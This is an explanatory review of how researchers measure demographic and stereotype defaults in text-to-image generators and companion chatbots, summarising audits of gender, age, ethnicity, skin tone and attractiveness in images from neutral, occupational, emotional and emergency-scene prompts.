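# Demographic and stereotype defaults in image generators and AI companion characters

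## What is a default, and how is it measured?

Text-to-image generators turn a written request into a picture, and companion chatbots hold a conversation in the voice of an invented character. Both use models that developers train on very large collections of pictures or text. A request to either almost never specifies every detail, so the model fills in the rest. If someone asks for a picture of "a person" without giving a gender, age or ethnicity, the model supplies them. The attributes it supplies most often are its defaults. A request that asks for a person but leaves these attributes open is called a neutral prompt.

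In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) sent the neutral prompt "a person, photorealistic" 400 times to each of two commercial generators, in the versions current in January 2026. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image returned a woman 99.0% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 returned a man 63.7% of the time. The people looked about 28 years old on average in Google's pictures and 31 in OpenAI's. Across this prompt and three similar ones, face-analysis software labelled roughly 96% of each model's people as white. These defaults are visible only across many pictures, so a single picture would not have revealed them.

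### From request to image

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the few stages that most current image generators share. In one of them, a text encoder converts the prompt into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers usually use a ready-made encoder, trained on material from the internet, without changing it. If that encoder places "doctor" closer to men than to women, the bias is already present before the generator produces an image.

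The generator then starts from random noise, a grid of random values, and removes a little of it at each of a few dozen steps, with the embedding guiding every step. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) ran the model FLUX.1-Dev for 21 steps and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for 28. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end.

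The same request yields many different pictures because the noise varies, which changes the face, pose and background. If 396 out of 400 pictures still show women, the noise has almost no influence on gender, and the prompt and the model almost entirely determine it.

Newer systems often add a language model at the front of this process. It may expand the request into a longer description (prompt rewriting), or it may replace the text encoder and read the request along with hidden instructions from the developer, called a system prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) write the second arrangement as two formulas. The embedding is e = f(u; s), where u is the user's prompt, the only input the user supplies, and s is the system prompt. The image is x = g(e, ε), where ε is the noise.

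Filters may also screen the prompt or the finished image. Smith and colleagues cite a user who asked for a photo of "a person with bipolar disorder" and got a content policy notice instead. Filters therefore remove some outputs before researchers can count them.

### From message to companion reply

A companion's replies come from a language model, which generates text one small piece at a time. Before each reply, the platform assembles a document that typically contains its own instructions, the character definition (the text describing whom the model should play), as much of the chat history as fits, and the user's latest message. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece based on all the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This repeats until the reply is complete. The random draws allow the same document to produce different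 replies, just as random noise allows the same prompt to produce different images.

The character definition complicates the idea of a default. If a user has written "a possessive boyfriend" into it, the possessiveness is the user's choice, and the model is following instructions. A default in the strict sense appears only where the definition leaves something open, for example when it gives only a name and a job and the model makes the character jealous. If a platform has many domineering male characters, they may therefore reflect what its users choose to write and read much more than the model's defaults.

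Chat history also makes companions harder to measure, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next and a slight early tendency can grow. An auditor can send the same opening message hundreds of times, but the conversations then diverge unless the auditor scripts them. Outsiders usually cannot read the platform's instructions. The measuring methods in the rest of this section come almost entirely from research on images and video and apply only partly to companions.

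### Default, association and amplification

The word "bias" is often used for several different findings. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian et al., 2024) reviewed 36 papers and separated bias in "default generation", where the prompt names only a person or a face, from bias in "occupational association", where it names a job. Of the 32 papers that dealt with gender, 23 studied occupations, so most of what researchers know about bias in image generators concerns associations.

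An association is a change in the output when the prompt mentions something, as when the word "nurse" leads an image generator to draw more women. The result is easy to misread unless it is compared with the model's own default. If a model draws women in 99% of its pictures of "a person" and 99% of its pictures of "a nurse", the word "nurse" has changed nothing, even though the nurses look like a stereotype. A model that goes from 30% women for "a person" to 90% for "a nurse" has a strong association. An auditor can also miss an association by pooling jobs. If a model draws every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman, a pool with equal numbers of each will look balanced.

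Amplification occurs when a skew is larger in a model's outputs than in its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it for two early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training images are public. For each occupation, they calculated how far the percentage of women was from 50% in the generated images and in the training images, then subtracted the second distance from the first. Women appeared in 25% of the training images whose captions mention an engineer and in 10% of the generated images of engineers. That gives |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 percentage points of amplification.

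But many training captions state the person's gender, and the prompts did not. When Seshadri and colleagues kept only the captions that name no gender, the share of women among engineers in the training images fell to about 10% as well, and the amplification for that job vanished, even though the model and its pictures had not changed.

The word "amplification" is also used for measures that do not compare a model with its training data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses "amplification gap" for the distance between a model's outputs and US labour statistics. *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) adds up how far each group's share lies from an equal share, and treats a total above 1.0 as amplification beyond the training data, although the formula does not include any training data. With six ethnic groups, a model that always draws the same one scores 1.67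 whatever its training data. Both measures are informative, but neither can show that a model has exaggerated patterns in its training data. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial generators, so nobody outside the company can show this directly for those models.

### Choosing a reference distribution

Interpreting a result such as "55% women" requires a reference distribution, meaning the number or set of numbers to compare it with. For amplification, the reference has to be the training data. For defaults and associations, several references are possible, and Smith and colleagues find two in regular use: equal shares for every group, which they call demographic parity, and real-world shares from a census or labour survey, which they call proportional representation.

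The choice of benchmark can change whether a model appears biased. In Gupta and Brown's audit, 55% of the teachers drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were women. That is close to an equal split, but 19 percentage points below women's 74% share of teachers in US labour data.

Comparing images with real-world figures also requires deciding which group of people the prompt refers to. Gupta and Brown acknowledge that "cleaner" could mean a janitor, a job in which about 29% of US workers are women, or a housekeeper, where the figure is about 89%. They used a weighted average of 46%. The four models they tested drew women in 8% to 20% of their pictures of cleaners, so women are underrepresented by any of these measures, but the gap ranges from 9 to 81 percentage points. "Scientist" is similarly ambiguous. The official category is 48% women, but it includes both physicists (about 20%) and psychologists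 (about 75%).

The region used for comparison matters as much. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared three generators with US census data, using prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname. It measured the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. This equals the fraction of images that would have to change group for the two to match. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census data, at 0.452, against 0.310 for Flux Schnell and 0.312 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast. Part of that distance arose because it drew many people whom the labelling software classed as Asian, which Mucher and colleagues point out is closer to the world population. The same model also produced the widest range of skin tones of the three,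 so whether it ranks worst or best depends on the comparison.

Many researchers choose equal shares because they are easy to define. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a study of video generators, states that its even split is a diagnostic benchmark, not a claim about how the world is or should be. This is a sensible way to use any reference, but it leaves open which one a model should match. Auditors who commit to a target seldom say how close a model must come to it. Smith and colleagues found only a few studies with an explicit tolerance, so "biased" in this literature usually means "some distance from the target".

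### Two measures

Cai and colleagues use two simple scores that make results comparable across models. The gender balance score is

(men − women) / total.

The score runs from −1 (only women) through 0 (an even split) to 1 (only men). Eighty men and twenty women give (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.6. The share of men is the score plus 1, divided by 2, which here is (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8. A score of 0.5 means three men for every woman. In Balestri's test, the prompt "a person" gives −0.98 for Google's model and about 0.27 for OpenAI's.

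The diversity index can measure more than two groups. It is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each group's share, which equals the chance that two outputs picked at random belong to different groups. If 70% of the people are in one ethnic group and 10% in each of three others, the index is 1 − (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.48. Four equal groups would give 0.75. For the ethnicity labels in Balestri's study, pooled over all four prompts, the index is about 0.08 for Google's model and 0.06 for OpenAI's, so two random pictures from either one will nearly always carry the same label.

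The diversity index is the same whether 96% of the people are white or 96% are Black. Its maximum also depends on how many groups the auditor defines (0.5 for two, 0.75 for four, 0.86 for seven), so values from studies with different category lists are not directly comparable. The diversity index and the gender balance score are both estimates from a sample. Gupta and Brown calculate that 100 images estimate a share near one half only to within about 9.8 percentage points either way, which is roughly 0.2 on the gender balance score. Quadrupling the sample halves that margin. The diversity index is also too low on average when there are very few outputs, by about a tenth of its value with ten outputs.

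### Who labels the people

Every gender or ethnicity label on a person in a generated picture records a perception by a human or a program. The pictured person has no actual gender or ethnicity, so careful studies refer to perceived gender and perceived ethnicity.

Human coders are the usual standard, but they disagree considerably about ethnicity. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two people labeled 648 images from a large web collection. On ethnicity, they had a kappa of 0.654 with each other, and the project's classifier had a kappa of 0.638 with them. The classifier agreed with the two people almost as well as they agreed with each other, and there was no firmer standard to test it against.

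Mucher and colleagues, who used fewer categories and plain ID-style portraits, found agreement of 0.786 between two human raters and 0.715 between the humans and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement dropped to 0.463 for the Hispanic category, mostly because raters disagreed about whether a person was Hispanic or white. They note that Hispanic describes an origin, and people of Hispanic origin can look any way. Audit figures for Latino people are therefore less reliable than most others.

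Since human labelling is slow, most audits use software. Face classifiers such as DeepFace and FairFace are trained on labelled photographs of real people. To test them on synthetic faces, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön generated images of groups from prompts that specified each person's gender and race, producing 1,832 faces with known intended labels. FairFace matched the intended race 95.7% of the time and the intended gender 99.7%. DeepFace, which Balestri used, as did Gupta and Brown, matched them 87.7% and 92.7% of the time. These figures probably overstate the software's accuracy. A prompt for "Black women" is likely to produce faces that are easy to classify, and the test left out the Middle Eastern and Latino categories because classifiers often confuse them with others.

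Vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, are the newer option. Cai and colleagues found single models unstable and prone to inventing attributes, so they took the majority answer from three. A subtler problem is that the measuring tool and the system being measured can share parts. For example, Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP, a model that links images to text, to label gender in images from Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder to read its prompts.

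According to *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023), measured group shares can be well off even when a classifier's accuracy is high, because errors need not cancel out. For example, a classifier that recognises every man but mistakes one woman in ten for a man is 95% accurate on an evenly split set, yet it reports 55% men. Uneven errors like these occur in practice. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), the software that rated attractiveness erred on 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones. The right test, given in the same paper, is whether the errors could be as large as the skew. Errors could easily produce a five-point gap between two models, but they could not plausibly turn an even split into 99% women.

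Gender labels have a cruder limit, because nearly all of these tools offer only two. Only 6 of the 36 papers in Wan and colleagues' survey considered genders other than male and female. An androgynous face is therefore labeled male or female, or its image is discarded. Seshadri and colleagues, for example, discarded every image that CLIP labeled with less than 90% confidence. Girrbach and colleagues added an "unclear" label, a modest improvement that few audits have copied.

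Researchers can measure skin tone instead of assigning people to contested ethnic categories. The older Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight, and distinguishes light tones more finely than dark ones. The Monk scale has ten shades and covers dark skin better. Some researchers instead record lightness as a continuous number. All of these methods measure pixel colour, which depends on lighting as well as skin. Balestri corrected for the colour of the light and masked out eyes and lips. Google's images of a "person" still averaged 5.1 on the Monk scale (10 is darkest), against 3.5 for OpenAI's, even though face software had labelled nearly everyone from both models as white. Make-up may explain part of the difference, because the women often wore blush and contouring, which the software measured as darker skin.

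Measurements of companion characters use text. The character definition often states a gender, so the gender balance score is fairly easy to apply. Temperament is harder to measure because readers have to judge from a description or a conversation whether a character is "possessive" or "caring". Researchers therefore need to check how well readers agree, just as they need to for ethnicity in pictures.

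## Whom do image generators draw when asked for "a person"?

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the newest open version of that generator. They made 50 images from the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person" and 50 from each of 135 more specific prompts, such as "a man" or "a person from Europe". They then measured which of the specific sets the "person" images most resembled, without labelling the people in them. They used CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers. To compare two sets, they paired every image in one with every image in the other and calculated each pair's cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as the two lists become more alike. They then averaged the 2,500 scores.

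The "person" pictures had a similarity score of 0.64 with pictures of men, 0.59 with pictures of women and 0.41 with pictures of people of nonbinary gender. By continent, they were most similar to pictures of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68), and scored just over 0.4 for Africa and Asia. By country, the score was highest for the United States (0.77) and lowest for Papua New Guinea (0.31). Ghosh and Caliskan concluded that the model's default person was a light-skinned Western man.

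The "man" part of that conclusion is the weakest. These are similarity scores, so they do not measure how many of the 50 people looked male, and 0.64 is close to 0.59. The regional gap is much wider, and visual inspection confirmed that the "person" pictures showed light-skinned faces. CLIP's own biases may have influenced all of these scores.

### Two commercial generators in January 2026

By 2026, the default gender depended on the model. Balestri's audit of 3,200 pictures, whose results for "a person" appear above, also tested "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Across the four prompts, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 93.7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time.

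| Prompt | Gemini: women | Gemini: average age | GPT: women | GPT: average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5% | 24.1 | 0.8% | 33.7 |
| a person | 99.0% | 28.1 | 36.2% | 31.2 |
| an individual | 89.8% | 25.3 | 8.0% | 32.9 |
| someone | 99.5% | 28.5 | 72.5% | 29.0 |

Google's model drew mostly women whatever the wording. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew almost no women for "a human being" but a clear majority of women for "someone", although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. It therefore has no single gender default. The 70.6% figure is an average over four phrases, and a different four could have given a quite different number.

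The software labelled about 96% of each model's people "white". It labelled none of Google's 1,600 people Black or Asian. Of OpenAI's 1,600, it labelled 38 people Black and 6 Asian.

These labels all come from one program, DeepFace. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, by Wei, Gulati and colleagues, tested DeepFace on 40,000 generated faces whose prompts had specified the person's attributes. DeepFace matched the intended gender 81% of the time and the intended ethnicity 76% to 80% of the time, depending on the number of categories. It put only 37% of faces in the correct age band out of five, so the average ages in the table are rough.

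Errors on that scale cannot explain why OpenAI's model reversed between two phrases, but they might explain its result for "a person". If DeepFace classified every man correctly but misclassified 27% of the women as men, an evenly split set of pictures would be counted as 63.5% men, close to the 63.7% that Balestri found. There is no evidence that DeepFace made this error on these pictures, but the male default for "a person" is much less certain than the one for "a human being".

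The "white" label is also more reliable for OpenAI's model than for Google's. Depending on the prompt, 89% to 94% of the people OpenAI's model drew had one of the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, compared with only 28% of those Google's model drew for "a person". The make-up that Balestri noted may explain part of this difference. But Google's model drew women just as reliably for "someone", and 69% of those had one of the two lightest types. Unless the make-up was much heavier for one phrase than for the other, something else also differed between the two sets of images, and some of the people DeepFace labelled white may not look white to a human viewer.

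### Eight open models

Wei and colleagues audited eight models that anyone can download, four from Western developers and four from Chinese developers, all released between 2023 and 2025. They used a neutral prompt to ask each model for a photorealistic, front-facing portrait of a person. They kept 1,000 faces per model and labelled them with FairFace, whose labels had matched the intended gender in 99% of test images.

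| Model | Developer's region | Women | Black | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | West | 36.0% | 8.8% | 78.5% |
| Proteus V0.3 | West | 3.0% | 0.9% | 91.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | West | 17.2% | 13.9% | 97.4% |
| SANA 1.5 | West | 95.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | China | 82.2% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-Image | China | 12.7% | 20.1% | 82.1% |
| Kolors | China | 46.2% | 0.3% | 93.0% |
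| Wan2.1 | China | 47.2% | 20.0% | 98.1% |
| *World population* | | 49.7% | 16.9% | 62.7% |

All eight models default to young faces, the only default they share. Across the models, 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old. Only 8% looked 40 or older, compared with 37% of the world's population, and 0.5% looked 60 or older. The Western models' faces also skew young compared with the populations of the United States and Europe, as do the Chinese models' faces compared with China's population. SANA skewed youngest, with white teenage girls in more than 60% of its pictures, although FairFace often confuses teenagers with people in their twenties.

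The white default is common but less uniform. Across all the models, 49% of the faces were white, 26% Asian, 8% Black and 17% in a pooled category of Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, which neither the software nor human raters could reliably tell apart. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the world's people are white, though their population figures are rough because they mostly assign each country's whole population to one group. Proteus, SANA and Kolors each drew more than 80% white faces, so the other five models averaged at most about 30%. Most of these models therefore overrepresent white people relative to the world's population, but the two commercial generators, which drew almost only white people, are at the extreme end.

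Counting age, gender and ethnicity separately can miss combinations that are rarely drawn. If the three were independent, young Black women (under 40) would make up 0.627 × 0.497 × 0.169 = 5.3% of the world's population, but they made up 1.3% of the generated faces. Four models drew none because they drew almost no Black people. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did draw Black people, but they were disproportionately men. Young Black women made up 0.6% of its faces, compared with the 2.3% expected from its own shares of young, female and Black faces.

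### Chinese models and Chinese prompts

Hunyuan was the only model from a Chinese developer whose default person looked Chinese, with about 90% Asian faces. Its results show that the white default is avoidable, though Hunyuan's own default is equally narrow.

Wei and colleagues found that the Western and Chinese models had similar average output, and concluded that a model's region explains much less than the choices made for that particular model. They make a convincing case that those choices matter. The similar averages are weaker evidence that region matters little, because averaging cancels out opposite extremes. Women make up 38% of the faces from the Western group and 47% from the Chinese group, while individual models range from 3% to 95%. With four models in each group, only a very large regional difference could have reached statistical significance.

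When Wei and colleagues translated the neutral prompt from English into Chinese for the four Chinese models, white people remained overrepresented. For Hunyuan, Qwen and Wan2.1, the paper's main text reports a larger white share, while its supplement reports a slightly larger Asian share. Both could be true if the other groups' shares shrank. The gender and age distributions barely changed in those three models.

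In Kolors, by contrast, the share of women fell from 46.2% with the English prompt to 0.3% with the Chinese one, even though the Chinese wording doesn't specify gender. If tested only in English, Kolors would have ranked as one of the two most balanced of the eight models. Language had a milder effect in *BAFIS* (2026), which compared English and German prompts naming occupations. The German prompts reduced the gender skew for most categories but increased the ethnic skew.

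### What an emotion word changes

Wei and colleagues then added one word to the prompt, asking for "a happy person", "an angry person" and so on, again with 1,000 faces per model. The table pools the results from all eight models.

| Emotion in prompt | Men | White | Black | Asian | 40 or older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.6% | 49.0% | 8.0% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
| happy | 57.7% | 42.7% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 5.9% |
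| sad | 73.9% | 72.7% | 2.7% | 10.6% | 20.9% |
| surprised | 79.5% | 83.9% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| fearful | 73.3% | 81.8% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 23.5% |
| disgusted | 90.8% | 81.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 43.3% |
| angry | 95.4% | 63.1% | 13.1% | 2.5% | 59.4% |

Prompts for anger, disgust, fear and sadness all produced people who were older, whiter and more often male, though these words are supposed to change only the expression. Asian faces nearly disappeared in images of anger and disgust.

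Some results do not fit a simple rule that unpleasant emotions produce older white men. Anger also raised the share of Black faces, from 8% to 13%. Surprise, which is neither clearly pleasant nor unpleasant, produced more men and more white people but made nearly everyone look 20 to 39. Despite the paper's title, "happy" left the share of women unchanged at 42%, and its main effect was to more than double the share of Black faces.

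Prompts for anger, sadness and fear all produced more men, whereas people in psychological studies tend to associate anger with men but sadness and fear with women. This suggests that the models do not simply copy human stereotypes. Misread expressions are an unlikely cause, since FairFace recognised at least 97% of the women under every emotion when the prompt specified gender. The figures for fear may be less reliable, however, because many fearful people covered their faces with their hands, and the researchers replaced any image in which the software found no face. That removed 29% of the first batch from Wan2.1 and 21% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. If the models drew women in this pose more often than men, the figures overstate the share of men.

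### Models released later in 2026

Several newer generators have appeared since these two audits collected their images. The later studies below either put the person in a particular scene, job or place, or measure something other than group shares. They test how far the pattern extends, but none updates the January figures for "a person".

For *EmergencyBias* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues asked seven models for scenes such as a flood or a fall on a subway platform. The models included Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Seedream 5, FLUX.2-pro, Qwen-Image-2 and the older GPT Image 1.5. When the prompt did not specify the people's attributes, 86% of those in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders were men. More than half of each group looked middle-aged, so the tendency to draw young people in portraits does not extend to every kind of picture. The gender skew varied greatly by model. It was equivalent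 to a split of about 59 to 41 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and about 95 to 5 for Qwen-Image-2512.

The most common skin tones in these scenes were medium (4 to 6 on a ten-point scale), and fewer than 7% of the people had dark skin. These results differ less from the earlier ones than they seem to, because the same face can have "medium" skin and be labeled "white", as was often the case in Balestri's audit for the images Google's generator produced of "a person".

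Who appears in a picture also depends on how many people the prompt asks for. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) compared pictures of a single software engineer with pictures of a team, using GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4. In the team pictures, GPT Image 2 showed no significant preference for men, and Imagen 4 favored men much less than it did in pictures of single engineers. Most teams also had a mix of skin tones. A model can evidently vary the people within one picture while repeating the same kind of person across separate portraits, so results for "a person" are a poor guide to results for "a group of people".

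Other results suggest that the light-skinned default persists. Mucher and colleagues tested Imagen 4 Fast with prompts based on surnames, places and occupations. For every prompt where the census share of Black people was above 5%, the images showed a smaller share of Black people than the census. The gap was largest for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black. In Gupta and Brown's occupation images, the white share rose slightly over four versions of Stable Diffusion, from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in version 3 Medium.

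Missing images also complicate audits of the newest systems. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), and for 44.0% of those about race, while GPT Image 2 failed on 0.3%. Many of these prompts named a group, such as "Persian people", so the rate for the prompt "a person" may be far lower. But when refusals are common, two models' averages cover different sets of requests.

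Image generators also tend to draw people as more attractive than real people. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators from 2022 to 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. Most prompts gave an ethnicity, a sex and a job, and none mentioned appearance. American adults then rated the attractiveness of a sample of the faces from 1 to 7. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, the faces scored higher than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. Automated scores suggested that this gap was closing in newer versions, but the human ratings did not. In the human ratings, OpenAI's gap shrank only from 2.06 to 1.81 points between GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2, and Midjourney's grew from 0.97 to 1.62 between versions 6 and 8.

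This flattery is uneven. On Alvero and colleagues' main automated measure, white faces scored 0.23 standard deviations above Black faces in real photographs and 0.61 above them in generated images. Some older defaults were more overtly sexual. In Ghosh and Caliskan's 2023 study, a detector of sexualised pictures gave generated images of women from Venezuela an average score of 0.77 and those of women from the United Kingdom 0.16, although both prompts asked only for a front-facing photo.

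## Which stereotypes appear when the prompt names a job, an activity or a trait?

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used an early version of Stable Diffusion to generate 100 portraits from each of ten everyday descriptions that named no gender or ethnicity. Portraits of "an attractive person" had features such as pale skin and blue eyes. Those of "a thug" and "a poor person" had dark skin, and those of "a terrorist" had brown skin, dark hair and a beard. Every face for "a person cleaning" looked feminine. Bianchi and colleagues chose the descriptions as illustrative examples and judged the portraits by eye, so the results show that the model produced these stereotypes but not how many ordinary descriptions produce them.

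For ten occupations, Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP to match each generated portrait to the average photograph of a real woman or man, and of a white, Black or Asian person. All the flight attendants, nurses and housekeepers matched women, although women are only a slight majority of US flight attendants. Of the software developers, 99% matched white people, compared with 56% in US labour data. US cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but the model made most cooks non-white and most chefs white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks. Because the matching method had to put every face into one of three ethnic groups, the direction of these results is more reliable than extreme figures such as 99%. Bianchi and colleagues called the pattern "stereotype amplification", but they compared the images with the workforce, not the training data.

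Prompts that asked for the opposite of a stereotype often failed to remove it. "A white poor person" still produced mostly people with darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes added. "An African man and his mansion" produced a simple hut, and "a wealthy African man and his house" put the man in a suit but did not change the house. Adding "from diverse cultures" made the images of software developers and flight attendants more varied, but not those of terrorists.

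OpenAI's DALL-E had safeguards against such results and drew a range of people for job prompts, but when asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it showed her listening to someone else. The team's 2023 policy brief for Stanford HAI, *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, concluded that technical fixes are insufficient. The evidence for that is thin, because it consists of striking examples from DALL-E's first page of results, and the safeguards seem to have worked for job prompts, which OpenAI had probably targeted.

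Later models still show care workers as women and poorer people with darker skin, though less starkly. The newer audits of jobs, income and emergencies did not repeat the prompts that asked for the opposite of a stereotype, so they cannot show whether models still fail on those prompts.

### Chores, work, money and leisure

In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested five open models, two from the Flux family and three from Stable Diffusion, on 3,217 gender-neutral prompts. The prompts covered 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. The activities came from US crowdworkers' descriptions of things they had recently done. Each model made 200 images per prompt, and a vision-language model labelled the gender of each person shown. The researchers discarded images that showed nobody, nobody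 of clear gender, or both a man and a woman, which left about 2.3 million of the 3.2 million images.

The table gives the share of women among the remaining images for groups of similar activities, averaged over the five models.

| Area | Activities with more women | Activities with more men |
|---|---|---|
| Household | laundry 68%, dishes 66%, making the bed 65% | mowing the lawn 15%, working on the outside of the house 5% |
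| Work | teaching 63%, working with animals 62% | job interviews 41%, regular work 34% |
| Money | shopping 83% | earning money or worrying about it 24% |
| Leisure | crafts 85%, yoga 83%, birthday parties 83% | watching films 10%, computer games 9%, football 2% |

Images of indoor chores showed women only moderately more often than men, and vacuuming and sweeping were close to even, at 56% women. The gender split was far more uneven for outdoor chores and leisure. Images of people looking after babies (88%) and pets (81%) showed mostly women. Places showed a similar pattern, with women making up 68% of people in schools, 9% in industrial workplaces and 7% in car-related places. Most office settings, such as conference rooms, also contained mostly men.

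Some of these skews partly reflect how people spend their time. Girrbach and colleagues cite studies in which men did more of the mowing and young men spent more time than young women on television and computer games. Labour surveys don't cover most of these activities, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown, though it seems unlikely that nine in ten people who watch films are men.

The filtering step also distorts a few figures. For a group of activities that parents do with their sons, the result was 2% women. But the filter would normally remove a picture of a mother with her son, because it shows both a woman and a boy, and keep one of a father with his son. The 2% is therefore almost no evidence of which parent the models draw more often.

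Girrbach and colleagues ranked the prompts by the share of women in each model's images and found closely matching rankings across the five models. The correlation between pairs of models, where 1 means identical rankings, ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 for occupations, from 0.71 to 0.87 for activities and from 0.58 to 0.87 for objects. Models with similar rankings can still differ in how many women they draw overall. All five models come from only two families, which probably raises the correlations.

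### "Competent" and "warm"

Psychologists have found that people tend to see men as more competent and women as warmer. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) tested whether image generators make the same link. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance and generated 1,344 images with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. Of these, 576 came from the prompt "color portrait photograph of a person" and from versions that asked for a "competent person" or a "warm person". The share of women was as follows.

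| Platform | Person | Warm person | Competent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% |

Adding "competent" to the prompt lowered the share of women on every platform. In Stable Diffusion XL, women were a large majority by default but appeared in none of the 64 images of competent people. Midjourney's images of competent people were split almost evenly between women and men, so an auditor who tested only that prompt would have called the model fair and missed that the share of women had fallen 42 percentage points from the model's default.

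Adding "warm" to the prompt barely changed the share of women in the images, although Weinmann and colleagues had predicted that it would rise. On two platforms the share was already too high to rise much, but it did not rise in DALL-E either, where there was plenty of room for an increase. They suggest that the models may have treated "warm" as a reference to temperature, since some of the people wore woolly hats.

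They had also predicted that the plain "person" prompt would produce more men than women, but it produced more women. They suspect that the word "color" may have raised the share of women. That is plausible given how much small changes in wording affected this share in Balestri's test of "a person" and its near-synonyms.

### How the models pose women

A model can do well on how often women appear and badly on how it presents them, or the reverse. According to *The Digital Mirror* (2025), an earlier study by Sun and colleagues of 15,000 DALL-E 2 pictures found that women in mostly female occupations smiled and lowered their heads more often than men did.

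In their own test of presentation, Weinmann and colleagues asked for "a man" or "a woman" so that the gender of who appeared would not affect the comparison. In the resulting 768 images, they measured three things that earlier research links to how dominant or subordinate a person seems.

- Men's faces filled 13% of the picture on average and women's 10%. The difference appeared in DALL-E and Midjourney but not in Stable Diffusion.
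- Women smiled more broadly. Nearly everyone smiled in DALL-E and Stable Diffusion and almost nobody did in Midjourney, so the planned count of smiling faces was useless. The researchers measured the curve of the lips instead, which averaged 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 for men.
- Women tilted their heads to the side by 7.7 degrees on average and men by 5.6. The gap was large in DALL-E, slight in Stable Diffusion and absent in Midjourney.

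These differences are much smaller than the effect of "competent" on who appears. Most viewers would not notice two degrees of head tilt in one picture, though it could matter over millions of pictures. DALL-E was the most balanced of the three models for "a person" but had the largest gap in head tilt, so balance on one measure does not imply balance on the other. Weinmann and colleagues did not measure clothing, so their study cannot show whether the models dress women in stereotyped ways.

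The researchers collected the images in two rounds four weeks apart, in March and early April 2025, to guard against a temporary quirk in one of the platforms. The article pools the rounds and reports no change between them, though four weeks would be too short to show a trend anyway.

### Who is in danger, and who is standing by

The emergency scenes of Tang and colleagues, in which most of the people were men, also show who is in danger and who is watching. When the prompt left gender open, women appeared about twice as often watching an accident as suffering one, the opposite of the stereotype of a man rescuing a helpless woman. People in danger also had light skin less often than bystanders did (27% against 43%). This second difference needs some caution because a person under water or in a smoke-filled room is harder to label than a bystander.

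Tang and colleagues generated 1,050 images of matching scenes without an emergency to test whether the emergency itself mattered. Their gender bias score is the distance from an even split in percentage points. It rose from 15.5 in the ordinary scenes to 27.3 in the emergencies, equivalent to going from about 65 men in every 100 people to 77. The scores for age and skin tone also rose, but by less.

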